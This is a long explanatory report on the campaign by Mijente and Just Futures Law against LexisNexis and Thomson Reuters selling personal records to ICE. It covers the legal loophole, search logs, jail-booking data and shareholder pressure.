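# The Mijente and Just Futures Law campaign against data sales to ICE by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters

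## How commercial personal records reach immigration agents

Mijente is a US organising group for Latinx and Chicanx communities, and Just Futures Law is a legal organisation that works alongside immigrant groups. Both campaign to stop the information companies Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis from selling personal records to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that arrests and deports people. In this role the companies are data brokers, which collect records about people from many sources and sell access to them. An agent with a subscription can find out where someone lives without asking a judge, a phone company or the local police.

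Activists founded Mijente in 2015 to organise against migrant prosecutions and deportations, and the group began its #NoTechForICE campaign in 2018. In Library Journal's *#NoTechforICE Campaign Protests Data Vendor Contracts with ICE*, Mijente spokesperson Joe Rivano Barros said the campaign began because agents who had once raided restaurants and workplaces were now waiting outside people's homes, banks and children's schools, and members wanted to know how ICE knew where to go. Just Futures Law launched in 2019. Its four founders had all worked at the National Immigration Project, an immigration lawyers' group, according to Justice Power's *Just Futures Law*.

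Mijente, the National Immigration Project and the Immigrant Defense Project published the campaign's earliest report, *Who's Behind ICE*, in October 2018. It dealt mostly with Amazon, which hosts government data, and Palantir, which builds ICE's case-management software, and gave data brokers little more than a page. That page put the potential value of ICE's contracts at the time for the Thomson Reuters database at more than $46 million, and quoted a contracting document that required the database to connect directly to Palantir's analysis software. The three groups asked cities and states to drop any broker that worked with ICE.

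By November 2019, law professors, librarians, lawyers and students had published an open letter, #NoTechForICE's *Reuters & RELX*, calling on Thomson Reuters and RELX, the parent company of LexisNexis, to end all contracts with ICE, DHS and Palantir. Mijente backed the letter and Just Futures Law signed it. The signatories counted six Thomson Reuters contracts with ICE, worth up to $54.4 million, compared with $2.2 million for RELX. Within two years RELX had the larger share, because ICE signed a large contract with LexisNexis in February 2021 to replace the Thomson Reuters service.

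*The Data Broker to Deportation Pipeline* (Ahlawat, Ortiz and Shah, 2021), which came out of a fellowship that Mijente and Just Futures Law sponsor, gives the fullest account of what the campaign wants from government. It recommends that Congress pass a federal privacy law, require brokers to get consent before they collect sensitive data, and forbid them to sell "utility data" to the police. That category includes phone, internet, banking and education records as well as water and electricity records. The paper also recommends that states withhold utility records from law enforcement unless there is a criminal warrant.

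### From scattered records to one profile

Most lawyers know the two companies for their legal research services, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and RELX's Lexis, which nearly every US law firm and law school uses to look up cases. Lawyers and librarians are prominent in the campaign because they are paying customers of these services. Separately, Thomson Reuters sells a database about people called CLEAR, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a RELX company, sells one called Accurint. Both companies told The Intercept that nothing lawyers type into the research services ends up in these databases (*Lawyers and Scholars to LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters*, 2019).

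ICE has had access to CLEAR since at least 2010, according to *Thomson Reuters Corp*, a profile by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation. Xira's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE, Part 1* (2026) cites AFSC estimates that all DHS contracts totalled more than $161 million for Thomson Reuters companies between 2003 and 2021, and more than $172 million for RELX subsidiaries between 2005 and 2024.

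Some of the records are public: court files, property deeds, voter rolls, vehicle registrations and telephone directories. Others come from private firms. The most useful of these for finding a person have been credit headers, the identifying details at the top of a credit file (addresses, birth date, Social Security number), and utility records, which people create when they connect a phone or an electricity supply. Ahlawat, Ortiz and Shah traced one route for utility records. When a customer opens an account with one of 95 phone, internet, television and energy companies, the company passes the details to an exchange that held data on 218 million people. The credit bureau Equifax manages the exchange and shares data with both brokers. From the number of records and the data-sharing agreements, the researchers inferred that CLEAR's utility records "very likely" came from the exchange, but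 they could not tell whether police got such records through Accurint.

The exchange agreed in December 2021 to stop its data being sold to ICE, Library Journal reported, after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden. Replying to critics the next June, Thomson Reuters (2022) confirmed that CLEAR no longer held utility header data and that ICE's contract for CLEAR had expired in February 2021. An undated company page, Thomson Reuters' *Our most frequently asked questions about CLEAR*, also says that CLEAR doesn't include phone and utility account information, credit histories, employment history or precise location data. Lists of CLEAR's contents from 2018 to 2021, which critics still repeat, are therefore partly out of date.

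Licence plate reader data comes from roadside and car-mounted cameras that photograph passing plates and record the time and place of each image. Customers can search the images by plate number. The collection that Thomson Reuters resells, from the Motorola subsidiary Vigilant, held at least 7 billion records in 2021 and was growing by 150 million a month. In an April 2026 statement, Thomson Reuters (2026) said that the plate data is a separate product from CLEAR and cannot be used to follow a car in real time, and that its $22.8 million DHS contract does not include CLEAR.

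Less is known about where CLEAR data goes once a customer has it. 404 Media's *How Thomson Reuters Powers ICE and Palantir*, drawing on documents and unnamed sources, reported that ICE's own tools had long relied on Thomson Reuters data, and found indications that the data now goes into a Palantir system that ICE uses to choose neighbourhoods to target. Thomson Reuters says that Palantir is not a CLEAR customer and that its standard terms forbid passing the data to third parties. Both accounts could be true if ICE is the customer and Palantir only supplies the software.

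Accurint makes personal records more useful by linking those that belong to the same person. The software compares details that recur across records, such as a phone number, an address or an ID number, and files the matching records under one identifier, a LexID. LexisNexis has advertised 276 million LexIDs, compared with the 258.3 million American adults counted in the 2020 census. The fullest public description of the process is in the *Complaint for Damages, Declaratory, and Injunctive Relief* (2022), which three Illinois activists, Mijente and a Chicago group filed against LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Much of that description comes from the company's own help pages and brochures, but it remains one side's account because a court dismissed the case for lack of standing, according to a 2026 post on the contracts by Thakker, a Berkeley law student.

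An agent who opens Accurint's "Advanced Person Search" can enter a name, address, birth date or Social Security number. The form also accepts a former surname, another city, a driving licence number and the first names of two relatives. The results page lists the person's full name, age, Social Security number, present and past addresses with dates, and phone numbers with the carrier. Icons link to vehicles, property, criminal records and workplace. From this page the agent can also order a "Comprehensive Report", which adds relatives, neighbours and "associates", along with their details.

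Suppose an agent is looking for a man and knows only that his first name is Mateo, that he has a sister called Lucía, and that he once lived on Alder Street. (The people are invented, but Ahlawat, Ortiz and Shah found an Accurint case study that promotes a search on these three kinds of fact.) The agent enters the two first names and the street. Thousands of men in the database are called Mateo, but far fewer have ever had an address on an Alder Street, and perhaps one of those has a relative named Lucía. An old phone account links him to the street and includes his mobile number. He kept that number when he moved, and gave it last year when he registered a car under his mother's surname. The software has already joined the two records because the number matches, so the results page shows the address from the car registration above the Alder Street address, which has an end date.

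With the car's plate number, agents can then search a plate reader database for where the car is usually parked at night. LexisNexis said in 2022 that it does not give ICE licence plate images, so by its account ICE would have to run that search elsewhere.

This kind of matching also makes mistakes, and the software can merge the records of two people who share a name. One of the plaintiffs, Maria Fernanda Castellanos Ramirez, found the wrong Social Security number in her profile, along with several "associates" she did not know and a former partner she had not seen in eleven years. Checking one's own file is also difficult. When Thakker requested hers from LexisNexis under California law, she received ten double-sided pages by post, with a web link to the file halfway through the fifth page. The file stayed online for only 30 days, which had passed by the time she tried the link.

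ICE can search both databases for many names at once and get an alert when a new record appears for someone on a list. Thomson Reuters has also sold labour. A contracting document in #NoTechForICE's *Thomson Reuters Refines Target Lists for ICE In-House, Documents Show* required "trained analysts" at the contractor to work through leads before passing them to ICE's deportation branch.

The best-known attempt to measure this access is *American Dragnet* (2022), from the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology, based on two years' work, hundreds of Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests and a review of more than 100,000 ICE spending transactions. *American Dragnet* found that ICE could reach the driving licence data of 74 per cent of US adults, could learn the new address of 74 per cent when they connected gas, electricity, phone or internet, and tracked cars in cities home to 70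 per cent. It also cites a Thomson Reuters marketing letter suggesting that, when someone is hard to trace by the usual means, the details they gave to connect a utility may be the only current address and phone number available. The percentages do not show how many people ICE looked up or how many arrests began with a bought record, and the supply of utility data has since shrunk.

The centre reissued the study in May 2025 with a new foreword but, as it acknowledged, no new findings. It was still confident that the share of people in the driver and utility records was by then "much higher", citing the second Trump administration's disregard for privacy protections. That is a guess, and the 2021 cut-off suggests the opposite for utility records. The rest of the foreword is political argument. The original study ended with recommendations to Congress, but in the foreword the centre dismisses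 hope in policy change as "soothing nonsense". It asks readers to defend privacy as something people need to organise together, since data about one person now quickly yields information about many others.

### The data-broker loophole

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), if police conduct counts as a search, it must be reasonable, which ordinarily requires a warrant issued by a judge on probable cause. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a phone company. Police can often compel disclosure of such records with a subpoena, which does not require probable cause. Some statutes are stricter, such as the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts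 what phone and internet companies may give to law enforcement without legal process.

A purchase avoids these rules because the government compels nobody. The broker sells willingly, and the agency pays as an insurer or a debt collector would. Defenders of the practice add that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in something already for sale. The restrictions on phone companies provide little protection, since they govern what the companies give the government and barely address brokers who obtain the records later. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in a presentation to California's privacy agency, define the data-broker loophole as the purchase of information that would otherwise need "a warrant or other legal process." Buying a home address usually replaces a subpoena or a request to a state office, while buying a record of someone's movements may replace a warrant.

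Most of the argument depends on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain days or months of phone location records from a carrier, even though the carrier is a third party. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Court extended the rule to a few hours of location data from Google. In both cases, however, police had demanded the data rather than bought it. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither decision addressed purchases and that courts still have not squarely resolved the question.

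Legal writers disagree about how far the Constitution should limit agents' purchases of personal data. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, argues that *Carpenter* should cover purchases when the data is functionally equivalent to the phone records in that case. A Lawfare contributor goes further, arguing that sensitive data keeps its constitutional protection when sold, so agents will generally need a warrant to buy it. The government disagrees. According to FedScoop (2026), FBI director Kash Patel told senators in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information in a way "consistent with the Constitution". Even if Rahbar is right, *Carpenter* would not cover most of what CLEAR and Accurint contain, because an address history is much less detailed than a minute-by-minute track of a phone. Plate reader records come closer, though they capture a car only when it passes a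 camera.

Federal privacy laws also permit some of these disclosures. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing drivers' personal details except for listed uses, and a company that lawfully receives the records may resell them for a listed use. One listed use is by any government agency, including the police, in carrying out its functions, which covers ICE's use of the records for deportation. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 limits how banks and other financial institutions share customers' non-public information, with exceptions that include preventing fraud, reporting to credit bureaus and answering an authorised investigation. Brokers rely on such exceptions to sell credit headers. These exceptions depend on the purpose of each disclosure, so it is more open to dispute whether they cover a search made for a civil immigration arrest.

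Under current law, ICE may buy court and property records, and it may buy driver records for its own work. According to *End-Running Warrants*, an article on the constitutional question, warrantless purchases break no existing federal statute, which is why the campaign's allies in Congress have proposed new statutes. It is unsettled whether the Constitution limits the purchase of location histories, or, more broadly, whether a compiled profile deserves protection that its separate parts do not have.

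State laws protect personal records from ICE less than they seem to, because the agency can buy records from data brokers. The federal driver privacy law allows states to refuse ICE their driver records, and Oregon's legislature did so. The Georgetown researchers found that the state's motor vehicle department soon afterwards signed agreements to sell its licence records to Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two main brokers from which ICE buys driver data. Jail booking records have also reached ICE through brokers, despite sanctuary laws, the state and local rules that limit help to immigration enforcement.

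### The companies' defence and the campaign's answer

In its 2026 statement, Thomson Reuters defends CLEAR on the grounds that much of its data is public record, all of it is available under licence from other suppliers, and none of it is the sort for which police "traditionally need a warrant". The company also says the database has no field for immigration status. Customers must certify that they have a use the relevant statutes permit, so the defence relies partly on exceptions Congress wrote, and the company says it cuts off those who misuse the service. It says investigators use CLEAR when a child is missing or when they are pursuing traffickers, drug smugglers and people who exploit children.

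LexisNexis made a similar case in 2022, adding that ICE did not use its tool to remove people "unless they pose a serious threat to public safety". It said it had signed the contract on the understanding that the Biden administration would concentrate on people with serious criminal backgrounds. The assurance therefore depended on the priorities of an administration that left office in January 2025. The companies have also been vague about how they would know if ICE used their products more broadly. In 2019, Thomson Reuters told The Intercept that its services supported criminal investigations and priority cases, but its spokesperson did not clarify how the company could be sure that ICE was not also using them to deport people who posed no criminal threat.

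The campaign does not dispute that many of the records are public, but argues that compiling them creates a power that the scattered records never gave anyone. Ahlawat, Ortiz and Shah argue that without CLEAR or Accurint, ICE would have to get into dozens of incompatible databases and search each by hand, repeatedly. The plaintiffs in Illinois likewise distinguished bits of information in court files and archives from a single computerised dossier, which they said is what customers pay for. In August 2026, some two dozen other organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, made the same argument to Thomson Reuters. In their letter, EPIC's *End the Sale of Commercial Surveillance Products Circumventing Fourth Amendment Protections* (2026), they asked the company to withdraw from its existing government contracts and publish what those contracts cover.

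This is a strong reply to the claim that the data is mostly public, but a weaker one to the claim about trafficking, since a tool that quickly finds a deportee's address will find a trafficker's just as quickly. It does make the lack of a field for immigration status matter much less, because ICE has its own records of who is deportable but often lacks their current addresses.

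## The 2021 LexisNexis contract and what public records showed about its use

ICE's subscription to CLEAR ran out in February 2021, and the agency replaced it through an ordinary competition. In its solicitation, *Law Enforcement Investigative Database Subscription (LEIDS)* (2020), ICE asked bidders for an online demonstration and a few days' trial access for three of its users. It separated the database about people from the licence plate data so it could choose a different company for each. ICE awarded the database contract to LexisNexis Risk Solutions on February 25, 2021 for $16,819,344, according to its award notice, and Thomson Reuters won the plate data contract that May. Nothing in the solicitation connects the change of supplier with the campaign against Thomson Reuters.

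The price covered one year plus four one-year options, so the contract could last until February 28, 2026. In June 2021, without inviting other bids, ICE added Justice Intelligence, a product that supplies jail records. In its notice of the change, ICE gave the added cost as $4,750,899 and the new total as $22,132,743. That total is $562,500 more than the original price plus the added cost, and ICE did not explain the difference in the notice.

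Mijente gave a copy of the contract to The Intercept, which reported on it that April. The news was awkward for LexisNexis because in 2019, after the open letter against both companies, it had told law school staff in a mass email, "We are not providing jail-booking data to ICE." The company also said that it was not helping the agency "build data infrastructure" and that a competitor met ICE's core data needs. Less than two years later, LexisNexis took over the competitor's role, and four months after that it was also selling ICE jail-booking data.

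The email described the situation in 2019 and made no promises about the future, so the contract does not prove that it was false when LexisNexis sent it. But the email left out that ICE's National Criminal Analysis and Targeting Center had used LexisNexis databases since at least 2016, as DHS budget documents show. The center belongs to Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the part of ICE that arrests and deports people. It helps find people who are "amenable to removal", including some who are removable only because they are in the country unlawfully.

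LexisNexis spokesperson Jennifer Richman told The Intercept that the new contract complied with President Biden's enforcement priorities, but she declined to list the data it covered or say what rules would govern the data's use. The contract also forbids government customers to name LexisNexis in press releases, according to Community Resource Hub's summary of a Just Futures Law fact sheet. Just Futures Law took this as a sign that the company was hiding its role in deportations. But commercial contracts often restrict publicity, so the clause is weak evidence of concealment.

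### The search logs

In June 2021, Just Futures Law sent DHS a FOIA request, *Records Related to DHS Contracts for and Use of Identification Products* (2021). The group asked how many queries DHS staff had run on the two companies' products since September 2017, and how many warrants, arrests and prosecutions were associated with those queries. It sued on August 19. Just Futures Law's *JFL v ICE (Data Broker FOIA)* lists contract papers and details of ICE's use of Accurint among the documents the group eventually obtained, but no count of arrests or warrants.

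The usage logs cover March to September 2021, the first seven months of the contract. The Intercept's *ICE Searched LexisNexis Database Over 1 Million Times in Just Seven Months* counted 1,211,643 searches in the logs and 302,431 "reports", the longer files an agent can order on one person. Most of the searches went through Accurint. The largest named user in the article's table is Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the part of ICE that investigates crime and also assists with immigration raids, followed by ERO. The article does not assign a large remainder to any user.

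| Use of LexisNexis, March to September 2021 | Number | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches and reports, by division** | **1,514,074** | |
| HSI | over 630,000 | 42% |
| ERO | over 260,000 | 17% |
| Not assigned in the article | about 620,000 | 41% |
| **Searches, by type** | **1,211,643** | |
| Advanced Person Search | over 700,000 | 58% |
| Phone records | over 200,000 | 17% |
| Vehicle records | over 63,000 | 5% |
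| Social media profiles | nearly 10,000 | under 1% |
| Jail bookings | nearly 6,000 | under 1% |
| Other types | about 230,000 | 19% |

ICE had requested access for 11,000 users. If they all had accounts, they averaged about 110 searches each, or fewer than four a week, which is not much for an investigator. But use was very uneven. One person, whose name is blacked out, ran more than 26,000 searches, or about 120 a day including weekends, which looks more like working through lists than investigating individual cases.

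LexisNexis had already given its assurance about serious threats to public safety in a 2021 FAQ. The strongest evidence against that assurance is an internal email that Just Futures Law obtained along with the logs. On June 30, 2021, two days after ICE added the jail records, ERO's assistant director of enforcement told staff that the resource "should be widely utilized by ERO personnel" to find, arrest and remove noncitizens who undermine public safety and "the integrity of our immigration laws". The second phrase could cover almost anyone ERO can deport. The assistant director added that LexisNexis would teach ICE staff how to make the most of the data.

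The logs are weaker evidence because they don't include anyone's criminal record. They show that ERO, the deportation branch, was a heavy user, and that its targeting center used the service more than any other office, with 56,467 searches and reports. But ERO also deports people with serious convictions. The Intercept pointed to a Syracuse University analysis which found that growth in detention had come from people with no criminal history, but that analysis used data from 2019, under a different president, so it doesn't show whom ICE looked up in 2021. The Biden priorities that Richman cited are stronger evidence. They included border security as well as public safety, so an agent could follow them and still search for someone who had committed no serious crime.

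Dinesh McCoy, a Just Futures Law attorney who worked on the request, said that nothing in the records indicated that ICE confined the tool to serious criminal cases. The solicitation supports his point about controls. In it, ICE asked for license plate reader software that would make agents choose a reason code and type a note before every search. For searches about people, it asked for an audit trail but not a reason. ICE may therefore have no systematic record of why its agents ran those 1.2 million searches. Neither ICE nor LexisNexis answered The Intercept's questions about the logs.

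The Intercept also compared ERO's use with its arrests, writing that the branch made 72,000 arrests in "roughly the same period" after more than three times as many searches. The ratio is about 3.6 to one, but the 260,000 figure includes reports as well as searches, and the article gives no dates for the arrests. US agencies usually publish such totals by fiscal year. If the arrest total covers the twelve months to September 2021, the ratio for the seven months of the logs would be nearer six to one. Neither ratio shows how often a search led to an arrest, because an agent may search several times for someone without finding them, or collect someone from a jail without searching. The requested data on arrests associated with queries would have addressed this.

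Cinthya Rodriguez, a national organiser at Mijente, made a bolder estimate. Because one search can bring up relatives and associates, she suggested multiplying the 1.2 million searches by about three, and concluded that "perhaps 1 percent of the U.S. population was under ICE surveillance". The multiplication does give about 1 per cent, but it assumes that every search was for a different person, when an agent might look up the same person by name, phone number and car. It also counts relatives and associates as under surveillance if their names merely appeared in the results.

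The reports are a more cautious basis for estimating how many people were searched, since an agent would normally order one after finding the right person. If all 302,431 were about different people, they covered about 0.09 per cent of the population. The number of people searched could be much higher, because many searches never lead to a report and ICE had asked for a way to check many Social Security or phone numbers in one request. LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE* (2026) cites AFSC research that found the targeting center alone vetted more than 2.3 million people in the second quarter of 2022. That is about forty times the center's LexisNexis searches and reports in the seven months of the logs, so either most vetting relied on other systems or one logged search could cover a long list of people. It is impossible to tell which without the names, or at least a count of distinct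 names.

### Jail bookings and sanctuary laws

In June 2021, ICE added Justice Intelligence, a product that can notify it in real time when someone enters or leaves custody. The product comes from Appriss Insights, a LexisNexis subsidiary that collects booking records from jails. Sanctuary laws often forbid jail staff to tell ICE that they are about to release someone, which would let agents wait at the jail without needing an address. Justice Intelligence provides much the same information commercially.

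In a contracting document that Mijente and Just Futures Law shared with the press, ICE said it was working with LexisNexis partly because of an increase in police agencies and governments "that do not share information about real-time incarceration of foreign-born nationals". Just Futures Law's *Fighting Back Data Brokers* calls this the first time ICE acknowledged using brokers to get around sanctuary laws. ICE did not put it that way, but the group's reading seems fair, because the agency was paying for information that those governments had decided to withhold and gave their decision as a reason for paying.

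The most detailed account of the workaround covers Colorado, where county sheriffs run Victim Information and Notification Everyday (VINE), a system that alerts people to changes in a prisoner's custody. *Sabotaging Sanctuary* (Lackowski, Salgado and Freier, 2022) traced booking data from VINE to Appriss and from there to ICE. Mijente, Just Futures Law and several Colorado groups published the study in April 2022. Two Colorado College undergraduates co-wrote it, and the college's *CC Students Involved in Research About How ICE Skirts Sanctuary Laws* says The Guardian independently verified the findings.

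In *New Report Shows ICE Uses Data Brokers to Skirt Sanctuary Laws* (2022), a press release for the study, the Colorado Immigrant Rights Coalition said that ICE had signed the contract "for the explicit purpose of skirting Colorado's sanctuary policies". This overstates ICE's purpose, since its published reason concerned uncooperative governments in general. The coalition also said that Colorado law enforcement officials sat on LexisNexis's board of directors, which it called a glaring conflict of interest.

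Purchased data was probably only one of the ways ICE got information from Colorado's jails. ICE figures reported by Daily Dot show that the jails refused 19 per cent of its requests for notice of a release in 2019 and over 29 per cent in 2020. Federal data also suggests that some counties were not fully complying with the state's 2019 law on cooperation with ICE. The purchased data therefore made up for a growing but still partial loss of information from the jails. Nobody has published a count of the Colorado arrests that began with a purchased booking record.

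LexisNexis also manages data for police departments. The ACLU of Minnesota says a recent change in how the company does this may open the data to every subscriber, including ICE.

Officials in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, discovered that data their agencies had given LexisNexis for credit checks had later become available to ICE through the company's products, according to reporting that AFSC collected and LawNext repeats. The county has an ordinance against honouring ICE's requests to hold people in jail, and in April 2022 commissioners advanced a resolution to investigate ICE's use of data brokers to avoid such policies. In October 2025, during immigration raids across Chicago, the board still reapproved a contract with an "ICE-linked data firm", in the words of a South Side Weekly headline cited in EPIC's *Data Broker Harms to Immigrants*.

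Just Futures Law has argued from the number of searches that ICE was probably using LexisNexis to avoid sanctuary laws across the country, Fox News reported. The search logs are weak evidence for this. ICE's Chicago office ran just over 13,000 searches, according to Borderless Magazine's *LexisNexis' Contract with ICE Allows for Illegal Surveillance of Immigrants, Lawsuit Claims* (2023), or about 1 per cent of the total. Searches for jail bookings make up an even smaller share, though this may understate the use of jail data, because ICE bought Justice Intelligence only at the end of June and an agent who receives an alert does not need to search. ICE's stated reason for buying the data supports the national claim better, because it was not limited to any one state.

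### What ICE wanted the database to do

In June 2023, The Intercept's *LexisNexis Is Selling Your Personal Data to ICE* described the contract's work statement, which the journalist Asher Stockler had obtained through a records request. The article claimed that LexisNexis helped ICE target people before they had committed any crime. ICE had indeed written of "identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize", and of finding patterns and links in order to "automate" methods for detecting and monitoring relationships. Julie Mao, a co-founder of Just Futures Law, called this an admission that ICE aimed to watch people when no crime had taken place.

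ICE wrote the statement in December 2020, before it had chosen LexisNexis, and attached it to a solicitation open to any bidder. It describes what ICE wanted, and the passage about future crime comes from a broad summary of the agency's aims. The detailed requirements are more ordinary. The software had to remove duplicate records, rank search results by relevance, work on a phone and chart connections between people. None of the requirements includes a score for how likely someone is to offend. Software that charts a suspect's relatives does not predict crimes, but it can still lead agents to people who have done nothing wrong, which was part of Mao's concern.

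The figure of "over 11,000 users" is a good measure of the contract's intended size, but not a count of people who logged in. ICE was describing the system it already had, and it required the winning bidder to provide access for 11,000 users. The Intercept instead took the figure to mean that more than 11,000 ICE officials were using LexisNexis in 2021.

Thomson Reuters, not LexisNexis, won the part of the work that covered the license plate watchlists and searches described in the document, as The Intercept noted in an update. The watchlists would let agents upload up to 2,500 plate numbers at a time and get an alert whenever a camera recorded one of the cars. For immigration investigations, agents could also search five years of past sightings.

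ICE's account of the programme is still difficult to reconcile with a tool reserved for dangerous criminals. ICE described its mission mostly in terms of crime, but it named ERO among the intended users and, according to The Intercept, wrote that the programme served "the full spectrum of its immigration enforcement". It wanted help to "strategize arrests" and expected to save money on physical surveillance. Richman did not answer specific questions, but replied that the contract covered "only data allowed for such uses" and that the company's work broke no law or federal policy. Her reply defended the legality of the sales without addressing the company's earlier assurance about who would be deported.

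ICE also required the database to connect directly to its Palantir systems, so that agents could combine LexisNexis records with the agency's own analysis to "locate persons and assets of interest". In 2021 Richman had said that LexisNexis Risk Solutions had no "operational relationship" with Palantir, although RELX had been an early investor in Palantir. As with Thomson Reuters, that statement could be consistent with the requirement if ICE is the customer.

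### Renewals, and the plan to supply Palantir

More than 80 organisations, including Mijente, Just Futures Law and the Georgetown privacy centre, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas in February 2023, asking DHS to cancel the contract and stop ICE from using data brokers to get around local laws. EPIC (2023), which also signed, announced the letter on February 23, five days before the contract year was due to end. DHS could then have let the contract lapse by declining another year, but it did not. Going by the schedule in the solicitation, the Biden administration extended the contract in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the second Trump administration extended it for the final year in 2025.

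For some months after the contract's end date of February 28, 2026, it was unclear whether ICE still had access. In April, LawNext found that the federal spending website listed the contract as "completed", and could not confirm a successor. LexisNexis did not answer directly when asked whether it had signed one or intended to. Under the contract's standard terms, set out in ICE's *Attachment 1-Clauses*, the agency could require LexisNexis to continue the service for up to six months after the end date, until the end of August.

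On August 10, 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported that new procurement records showed ICE planned to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars more for "continued access" to data. The agency could put this data into a Palantir platform for use by ERO, among others. The word "continued" suggests that ICE had never lost the service, and the date would fit a six-month extension that was about to run out. The records show a planned purchase rather than a signed contract, but they leave little doubt that ICE meant to keep LexisNexis as a supplier. The next month, ICE also awarded a disputed surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, according to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026).

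Cox discussed the purchase in the context of ELITE, Palantir's neighbourhood-targeting system, which draws partly on commercial data. This does not establish that LexisNexis records go into ELITE, since ICE uses more than one Palantir product. A privacy assessment might have answered the question, but Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published the one the law requires for ELITE.

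A direct feed would also make search logs less informative. LexisNexis can record a search when an agent types a name into Accurint. If ICE copies the data into Palantir's software, agents could consult it there without LexisNexis recording anything, and only ICE's own records would show how often they did. Enforcement has also increased. ICE arrested more than 51,000 people in July 2026, whereas The Intercept had compared seven months of searches in 2021 with a total of 72,000 arrests.

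## Pressure from shareholders, lawyers and employees

Either company could stop selling to ICE without waiting for a court or Congress, and three groups can press them to do so. Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Law firms and law schools pay for the companies' research services and could in principle switch to other providers. Employees can object internally or talk to reporters.

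Mijente was most clearly involved with the lawyers, whose 2019 open letter it backed. The shareholder and employee efforts appear to have started independently. The B.C. General Employees' Union (BCGEU), a Canadian public-sector union that owns Thomson Reuters shares, filed the shareholder proposals through its own investment programme, as its *From the Shop Floor to the Boardroom* (2026) describes. The employees' protest grew out of an internal company chat in January 2026.

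### The votes at Thomson Reuters

BCGEU's first proposal, in 2020, won 7.6 per cent of the vote. In 2021 the union asked the board for a "human rights risk report" on the company's government contracts, and support rose to 19 per cent. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise large investors how to vote, both recommended the 2021 proposal. Chief executive Steve Hasker told the meeting that selling CLEAR to law enforcement had a "net societal benefit", according to Kerber and Dang, who covered the vote for Reuters, the company's own news agency.

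The proposal received 19 per cent of the vote. Woodbridge, the Thomson family company, held about two-thirds of the shares and opposed it. BCGEU's *70%+ of Independent Thomson Reuters Shareholders Demand Action on Human Rights Risks* put support among independent shareholders at over 70 per cent. Thomson Reuters had announced only percentages at the meeting, so the union estimated independent support from those and a turnout of "over 90%".

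The union's claim is correct if turnout was not much above 90 per cent. Woodbridge held about 67 of every 100 shares. If shareholders voted 90 of every 100, independent shareholders cast 23 of those votes. The proposal's 19 per cent equals about 17 votes, nearly three-quarters of the 23. That proportion drops below 70 per cent once turnout passes about 92 per cent. Even at full turnout, 57 per cent of independent shareholders would have been in favour.

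No proposal can pass against the wishes of Woodbridge, which currently holds roughly 68 per cent of the shares, according to LawNext (2026). If every other shareholder voted yes, a proposal would get 32 per cent of the vote at full turnout and about 24 per cent at 90 per cent turnout. Even a majority would not have bound the board, as Phan Nay (2026) points out in *No Human Rights Review for Thomson Reuters' Big Contracts with ICE*. The union can still win enough votes to embarrass the company into negotiating, as it seems to have done in 2021.

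| Year | What the union asked for | Share of all votes | Share of independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | An earlier version of the 2021 proposal | 7.6% | about 29%* |
| 2021 | A report on human rights risks in government contracts | 19% | over 70% |
| 2022 | A review of whether to adopt UN human rights principles | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| 2025 | Extension of those principles to generative AI | about 5%* | about 20% |
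| 2026 | An independent assessment of police and immigration use | 3.7% | about 15% |

*Estimates that assume a turnout of 90 per cent.

Thomson Reuters had offered its Trust Principles, the company's own code of independence and integrity, as its safeguard on human rights. The union's 2022 proposal asked the board to consider whether the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights would be a better safeguard. These are a voluntary standard under which companies identify and address harm that their business may cause or contribute to. PRI's *Human Rights Risk Assessment at Thomson Reuters Deutschland GmbH*, an entry in an investor network's database, lists the proposal as withdrawn. That year Thomson Reuters adopted the UN principles, carried out a human rights impact assessment, and promised to publish the main findings.

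Thomson Reuters' *ESG Materiality Assessment Summary* for 2022 gives little detail. It reports that a consultancy reviewed the company's policies, interviewed the managers responsible for them and confirmed "a strong, ethics-based, risk management approach". It mentions CLEAR once, in a list of existing safeguards that includes checks on the credentials of CLEAR's customers, and does not mention ICE.

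A second assessment followed in 2025, and this time the consultancy also interviewed people outside the company. Its findings were "largely similar" to those of 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *ESG Materiality Assessment Summary* for that year. Artificial intelligence was a new source of risk, and some risk ratings had fallen, including those for the people whose data the company holds. The company did not disclose the ratings or explain why they had changed. It listed helping people to see, correct and delete their data among its priorities, but again left out immigration enforcement. It also included the findings in a May 2026 revision of its *Human Rights Statement* (2023). When critics called the assessment unpublished that June, the company had published the main findings but not the full study.

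The 2026 proposal called for an independent study, narrower than a company-wide review, of how police and immigration agencies use the products, especially in combination with other firms' surveillance tools. The union could point to some evidence of such combinations. An ICE user guide for ELITE, the Palantir system for choosing neighbourhoods, names "CLEAR" as a source of addresses. 404 Media's *Thomson Reuters Shareholders Demand Investigation into ICE Contracts* reports that two DHS sources believed this meant the Thomson Reuters product.

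Other parts of the union's case were less well supported. *The Risk Multiplier* (2026), a BCGEU memo to investors, says that CLEAR has drawn real-time location data from the surveillance firm PenLink since at least 2022. Its main evidence is a privacy assessment by the Securities and Exchange Commission. By the union's own account, that assessment describes PenLink's software linking the data it collects to a person's CLEAR profile. This would let an investigator see both together without CLEAR holding any location data, so it doesn't contradict Thomson Reuters's statement that CLEAR has none.

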